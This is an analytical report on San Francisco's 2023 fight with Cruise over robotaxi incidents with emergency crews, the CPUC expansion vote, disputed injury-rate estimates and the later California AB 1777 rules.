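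The last two totals come from a wider set of complaints by the public and city workers. By 2023 the city was counting street interference incidents, which include driving errors as well as stops. Its 92 reports for part of 2022 covered only unplanned stops in travel lanes, so the rise from 92 to 431 does not measure how much Cruise's driving changed. The totals of 431 and 600 cover different periods, so subtracting one from the other does not give Waymo's share.

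Fire Department reports also rose for more than one reason. Cruise's cars had begun to appear in the daytime, when streets are busier, and crews were reporting a larger share of incidents than before. On 26 April a chief wrote that many incidents were going unreported and that he was telling battalion chiefs to make sure crews wrote them up. In June the department introduced a special form for driverless cars. Even so, city officials believed the totals were too low, because police officers, parking officers and school crossing guards could not stop work to file a report each time.

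The city's figures for groups of stalled Cruise cars contain an error. In the August letter, officials counted 21 such incidents since September 2022, excluding one in North Beach that month, but the rows of the accompanying table add up to 28. Seventeen of the 28 involved only two cars. Two involved eight or more, on 11 and 12 May 2023, less than two months after GM and Cruise told NHTSA that nothing on the scale of the Gough Street cluster had happened again. The table does not give locations or durations, so the scale of these two incidents is hard to judge.

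### Nicholson's position

Nicholson became the best-known critic of the robotaxis in 2023, but she did not ask for a permanent ban. "I'm not against the technology," she told the Los Angeles Times in June. She called the cars "not ready for prime time" and wanted the companies to fix the problems before expanding. She thought they could, given what else they had achieved with AI, and wondered why they had not made emergency scenes a higher priority.

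She acknowledged that the robotaxis' behaviour had not yet killed or injured anyone, but argued that it posed a risk because a fire can double in size in a minute and her department answered about 160,000 calls a year. At the August hearing she said that her crews could not keep an eye on a driverless car "when we've got ladders to throw", meaning to raise against a building. Kerr (2023), who covered the hearing for radio, also quoted her as saying that it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles". Five of the 55 incidents had happened in the previous week.

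Cruise spokesperson Hannah Lindow said the company was proud of its safety record over millions of miles and stayed in contact with emergency crews to learn from specific incidents. Some fire officials agreed that the company was cooperative. One told Mission Local in the spring that Cruise and Waymo had made every effort to be good partners, "but they do not have a good product".

### The hearing of 7 August

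Three days before it voted on expansion, the CPUC held a hearing to question both companies and the city about emergency crews. Much of the discussion was about how to move a stopped car.

A firefighter can usually get a human driver to move with a wave or a shout. With a driverless car, someone had to reach remote staff through the car's intercom or by phone. Luttropp said most firefighters did not carry phones on emergency calls, so they might have to radio a dispatcher, who called the company. Remote staff could then need several exchanges with the automated driving system before the car moved. City officials also said that both companies had blamed errors by their own remote staff when they reviewed sample incidents.

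The city also complained that Cruise cars failed to understand hand signals, and said its staff saw this happen every day. Cruise maintained that its cars understood people directing traffic. The city had no count of the failures, so its claim that they happened daily rests on what its employees said. On 3 August, after a fire knocked out the traffic signal at Scott and Oak streets, a Cruise car reportedly blocked traffic there for about 30 minutes while officers directed drivers by hand. An officer in the middle of an intersection cannot safely walk away to talk to remote staff about one car.

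In its slides, Cruise pointed to its training for emergency workers, which included in-person sessions, videos and a guide, and to an interaction plan that the DMV had approved. The city replied that separate training for each company was a burden, that a third robotaxi developer, Zoox, was expected soon, and that the training did not address the problems crews were having. It wanted the companies to improve their cars and remote staff instead, with better recognition of tape, cones and wires and faster ways to keep cars out of emergency areas.

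Cruise also gave new figures at the hearing, after repeated requests from the city for such information. Between 1 January and 18 July it had 177 vehicle retrieval events, nearly one a day, and they took 14 minutes on average. Cruise had previously told officials that its internal target was 10 minutes. It did not explain whether it measured the time from when a car stopped or only from when staff decided to send a crew.

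The 177 events cover only cases where staff came to collect a car, so they probably leave out the car that stood beside the engine on Balboa Street for half an hour.

Cruise's slides gave no total for encounters with emergency vehicles and no list of fixes. Cruise had told the city that its cars contacted remote staff whenever they detected lights and sirens, so the company should have had records of many such encounters. A total would have shown what share of these encounters appeared in the Fire Department's reports.

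## The fight over expansion and the weeks before the October crash

On 16 December 2022, six months after winning approval for paid driverless rides at night, Cruise asked the CPUC to let it charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco, at any hour and at up to 35 mph. It planned to start with 100 cars and add more at its discretion. The DMV had already approved driverless operation in most of the city, including downtown, but not on freeways, Treasure Island or several major roads.

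### The city's conditions and Cruise's reply

City officials filed a protest on 25 January 2023. The SFMTA proposed that the fleet grow in steps, such as 100, 200 and 400 cars. New paid service downtown, or on weekdays from 7 to 10 am and 4 to 7 pm, would have to wait until Cruise had gone at least several months without significantly disrupting streets and transit. The officials did not ask the CPUC to withdraw the 2022 approval.

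The city wanted to judge that from public monthly data on unplanned stops, driverless mileage and how far from the curb the cars picked people up. Officials could then calculate stops per mile and "lane minutes" of obstruction per mile. A car that blocked two lanes for ten minutes would add 20 lane minutes, so the second measure would reflect the length of blockages, which a count of stops would not. The public would have 30 days to study the figures before the CPUC approved any expansion.

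Cruise replied on 1 February, mostly about who had the power to decide. It argued that its updated Passenger Safety Plan met every CPUC requirement, repeated its 2021 argument about the DMV's role, and said that effects on traffic and transit lay outside the CPUC's jurisdiction. It also said it had already taken a gradual approach by starting with a small service at night. The CPUC largely accepted the procedural argument. Its rules do not allow a formal protest based purely on policy objections, so staff treated the city's filing as a comment. City officials answered in May that the DMV's approval set the outer limits on where and when Cruise could operate, and that the CPUC could set tighter ones for passenger service.

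Cruise had far more supporters than opponents in the proceeding. In the first round, the CPUC received 39 letters in favour from merchants, technology groups, neighbourhood organisations and disability groups such as the American Council of the Blind, the National Federation of the Blind and the United Spinal Association. The supporters expected easier travel for older and disabled people, safer streets, cleaner air and more business. The Los Angeles transport department and the California Transit Association wrote with concerns.

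The accessibility argument was strongest for blind people, who cannot drive and could use the cars Cruise already had. It was weaker for people in motorised wheelchairs, because Cruise was still developing a wheelchair-accessible version of its Origin and the CPUC did not require it to offer accessible rides in the meantime. City officials feared that robotaxis would take business from taxi and ride-hailing companies that offered them. Other disability groups, including the California Council of the Blind, wrote to the CPUC in the summer of 2023. According to the City and County of San Francisco, the disability community's letters and comments expressed interest in the cars, but also worries about the lack of accessibility rules and whether the cars could recognise disabled pedestrians.

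### The dispute over injury rates

On 11 May 2023 the CPUC published a draft decision that approved Cruise's request in full. The draft called Cruise's safety record good, noting that the company had reported only five collisions under its paid-service permit, none with injuries.

City officials replied on 31 May in the SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023). Reports of street interference by Cruise cars had risen from about 14 a month in the last seven months of 2022 to about 38 a month in the first four months of 2023. Of the reports that gave a time, 62% were of incidents between 7 pm and midnight, and 12% were of incidents during the morning and evening peaks. The officials could not tell whether the cars had more trouble in the dark or drove more at night, so the low share at peak hours did not show that Cruise was ready to operate at those hours.

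They also pointed out that the five collisions occurred over just 87,283 miles, at most a tenth of Cruise's recent mileage in California. That was about one collision every 17,500 miles. The average American drives 13,476 miles a year, so at Cruise's rate a typical driver would have a collision roughly every 16 months. The comparison is harsh on Cruise because robotaxi companies had to report minor contacts that human drivers often don't report.

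The SFCTA therefore made a second estimate, using only crashes with injuries but all the mileage it could find. From June to November 2022, Cruise had reported four injury crashes to NHTSA and 789,976 miles to the two state agencies:

4 ÷ 789,976 × 100,000,000 ≈ 506 injury crashes per 100 million miles

Cruise's rate was about 6.3 times the 2021 national figure of 80 injuries per 100 million miles. Some of the SFCTA's choices lowered Cruise's rate. It counted each crash as one injury even if several people were hurt, and it probably counted some miles twice.

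With so few miles, one more or one fewer crash would change the rate by about 127 per 100 million miles. Three crashes would have given a rate of 380, and five would have given 633.

Cruise had reached the opposite conclusion in a blog post that April about its first million driverless miles, reporting about half as many collisions as it would have expected from human drivers in a similar environment. Cruise counted all collisions, included only driverless cars and used a baseline from city driving, while the SFCTA counted injury crashes, included miles with a safety driver and used a national average.

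The CPUC rejected the city's estimate for two reasons. It argued that extrapolating from less than a million miles to 100 million, and then comparing the result with a national average, created too much error. It also thought the city had ignored the circumstances of the four crashes:

- In June, a speeding Toyota hit a driverless Cruise car during a left turn, the crash that led to the 2022 recall.
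- Also in June, a safety driver took over and swerved around a car backing out of a parking space, and a cyclist hit the Cruise car's rear bumper.
- In August, a Honda hit a Cruise car from behind at a red light, twice, and drove off. Both Cruise employees on board reported injuries.
- In September, a motorcyclist changing lanes hit the back of a Cruise car.

Three of the cars had a safety driver, and all the injuries were reportedly minor. The city had already warned against drawing strong conclusions from rear-end crashes, since NHTSA suspected that sudden braking by Cruise cars had caused some of them. But sudden braking does not explain the August crash, in which the Cruise car was waiting at a red light.

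The CPUC's first objection is only partly right. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only four crashes, but expressing it per 100 million miles changes the units without adding error. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 140 to 1,300 per 100 million miles. Even the low end is above 80, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

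The baseline is a bigger problem. The national average includes highways, where injuries per mile are lower than on city streets. It also counts only crashes reported to police, and according to Cruise's reports, nobody called the police at the scene of the cyclist and motorcyclist crashes. Without those two crashes, the rate falls to about 253, still three times the national figure, but the two that remain are too few to rule out chance. Only one of the four crashes involved a car with nobody at the wheel, and one crash is too few to estimate the safety of a driverless service.

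The CPUC dismissed an estimate based on 790,000 miles as too uncertain, but it called Cruise's record good after citing five collisions in about a ninth of that distance. Neither side had enough data to show how Cruise compared with human drivers, and there was even less evidence on deaths. The city later cited the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who had testified in July 2023 that the industry needed at least 100 million more miles to support a claim that its cars were safer.

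### The vote on 10 August

The CPUC approved the expansion by three votes to one, along with a similar request from Waymo, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). At the meeting, Commissioners John Reynolds and Darcie Houck and the CPUC's president, Alice Reynolds, all gave the main reason for the approval, which was that Cruise had met the existing rules. Those rules, which dated from 2020, required a DMV permit and a reasonable Passenger Safety Plan but set no minimum standard for how the cars performed.

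The CPUC agreed with the city that unplanned stops and encounters with emergency crews were hazardous, and found that some of these incidents broke traffic law. But it wrote that "these anecdotes" were not "a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change its decision. It wanted systematic data, and in May it had started work on new reporting requirements. City officials objected and asked the CPUC to finish those requirements before it approved any expansion.

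Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner leading work on new data rules, cast the dissenting vote. She disagreed with the description of the city's evidence as anecdotes, called the conclusion that the safety record was good "short-sighted" and wanted a better explanation of why the incidents happened. Complaints cannot show how often the cars failed per mile, so "anecdotes" is fair as a comment on frequency, but it is less fair to the Fire Department's written reports, which gave dates, places and details of specific events. The CPUC lacked better figures partly because it had never required the companies to provide them.

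The CPUC also wrote that no reported incident had caused "bodily harm to passengers or the public". The appendix to the same decision contradicts this, because it includes the June 2022 left-turn crash, after which people in both cars received medical treatment. The CPUC was probably referring to the five collisions under the paid-service permit. Cruise had received that permit only a day before the crash and had not yet begun charging for driverless rides, so the crash would not have been counted. It may well be true that none of those five collisions caused an injury.

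City officials had also asked for an environmental review, citing research that ride-hailing increases car trips by 43% to 61%, partly by drawing people away from transit, cycling and walking. The CPUC considered such effects still too speculative and said the expansion would produce the data to assess them.

The vote affected Cruise's income more than where it could operate, because it could already give free driverless rides across the city at any hour. The city overlooked those free rides when it later claimed that the decision would triple Cruise's mileage by tripling its paid hours. But being able to charge gave Cruise a stronger reason to grow. On 25 July, Vogt had told investors that Cruise's fleet of 390 driverless cars could reach several times that size within six months.

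### The next seven weeks

The day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled in North Beach, a neighbourhood with many narrow streets. Cruise first said that crowds at a music festival in Golden Gate Park, more than four miles away, had overloaded the mobile network, so the cars could not communicate properly with remote staff. Within a week it instead blamed interference by a pedestrian, without giving details.

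Both explanations worried the city. If a festival could disconnect the cars, an earthquake or power cut might disable hundreds of them when people needed the streets to evacuate. The other explanation implied that one pedestrian could cause a ten-car blockage even while the network was working. The City and County of San Francisco noted that Cruise had told NHTSA in March about a backup system with SIM cards from all three major carriers. However, Cruise had been describing the Origin, so the statement does not show what equipment the North Beach cars had.

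On 14 August two Cruise cars stopped near an ambulance crew treating a critically injured pedestrian, who later died in hospital. The Fire Department reported that the cars had delayed the ambulance's departure. Cruise disputed this, saying its video showed one car leaving the scene and enough room for the ambulance to pass the other. The death alone does not show that the cars delayed the ambulance or that a delay affected the patient's chances of survival.

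Around the same time, another Cruise car drove into a city paving site and got stuck in wet concrete. On 17 August, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was heading to an emergency with its lights and siren on. The passenger in the Cruise car was injured. City officials said the car had failed to yield as the law required.

The DMV responded the next day by asking Cruise to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night while it investigated. Cruise agreed, and this cut its fleet by half, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV had to ask because its only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. The city was unhappy that the cut was voluntary and its duration unclear, and pointed out that Cruise could still charge for rides downtown and at peak hours.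 Later that month, a Cruise car hit a backhoe on Gough Street while attempting an illegal left turn from the centre lane.

The city was meanwhile trying to undo the vote, and on 16 August it asked the CPUC to suspend the approval until the commission had considered a request to rehear the case. In the SFMTA's *San Francisco's Motion to Stay Resolution* (2023), officials argued that a pause would do Cruise little harm, since the company could keep testing and running its existing paid service. Without a pause, they expected the number of incidents to rise at least in proportion to the fleet.

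The city filed its full request for a rehearing on 11 September. It argued that the CPUC had used a simplified procedure meant for uncontroversial requests, with no formal hearing of evidence. The CPUC had questioned fire officials in public on 7 August, but nothing they said became part of the record for the decision. The city also argued that the CPUC had neglected its legal duty to protect the public and had broken the law by skipping an environmental review.

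On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the crash by not showing officials video of the dragging.

### What became of the city's requests

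The suspension gave the city more than it had asked for and left the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) with no expanded Cruise service to reconsider. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver in California, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. Like San Francisco, Los Angeles argued against a Waymo expansion on the grounds that the procedure was inadequate and the approval neglected public safety, but the CPUC refused a rehearing.

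The city had more success with the state legislature. AB 1777, dated 27 September 2024 (CalMatters, *AB 1777*), addressed several complaints from San Francisco's emergency services. Its main provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. The law requires companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, by phone or through a voice link in the car (AGORA, *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)*, 2024). The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, have it moved or let the emergency worker move it.

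This was still needed after Cruise was gone. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly.

Emergency officials can now also declare a zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet, but the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave. The California DMV announced the final rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and warned that it could restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violated a zone.

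Police can now act on moving violations too, but they still cannot fine the car. Instead, they issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer reports a clear danger of injury. The California State Assembly gives the starting date as 1 January 2026, but under the law the notices could not begin until the DMV's rules were in place, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives 1 July. The notices carry no set penalty, and officers do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on companies to report their own violations.

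The new rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, service area or operating hours without suspending its permit. In August 2023, the DMV could only ask Cruise to accept such limits.

Companies must report their driverless mileage and every "vehicle immobilization", much as the city requested in January 2023. For each immobilization, they must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for its first deployment permit to submit its record for the previous 12 months. But the definition of immobilization covers only stops in an active travel lane that end when someone retrieves the car or drives it, either on the spot or remotely. It excludes cars that eventually drive on by themselves,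 even after a delay as long as the one on Balboa Street in July 2023.
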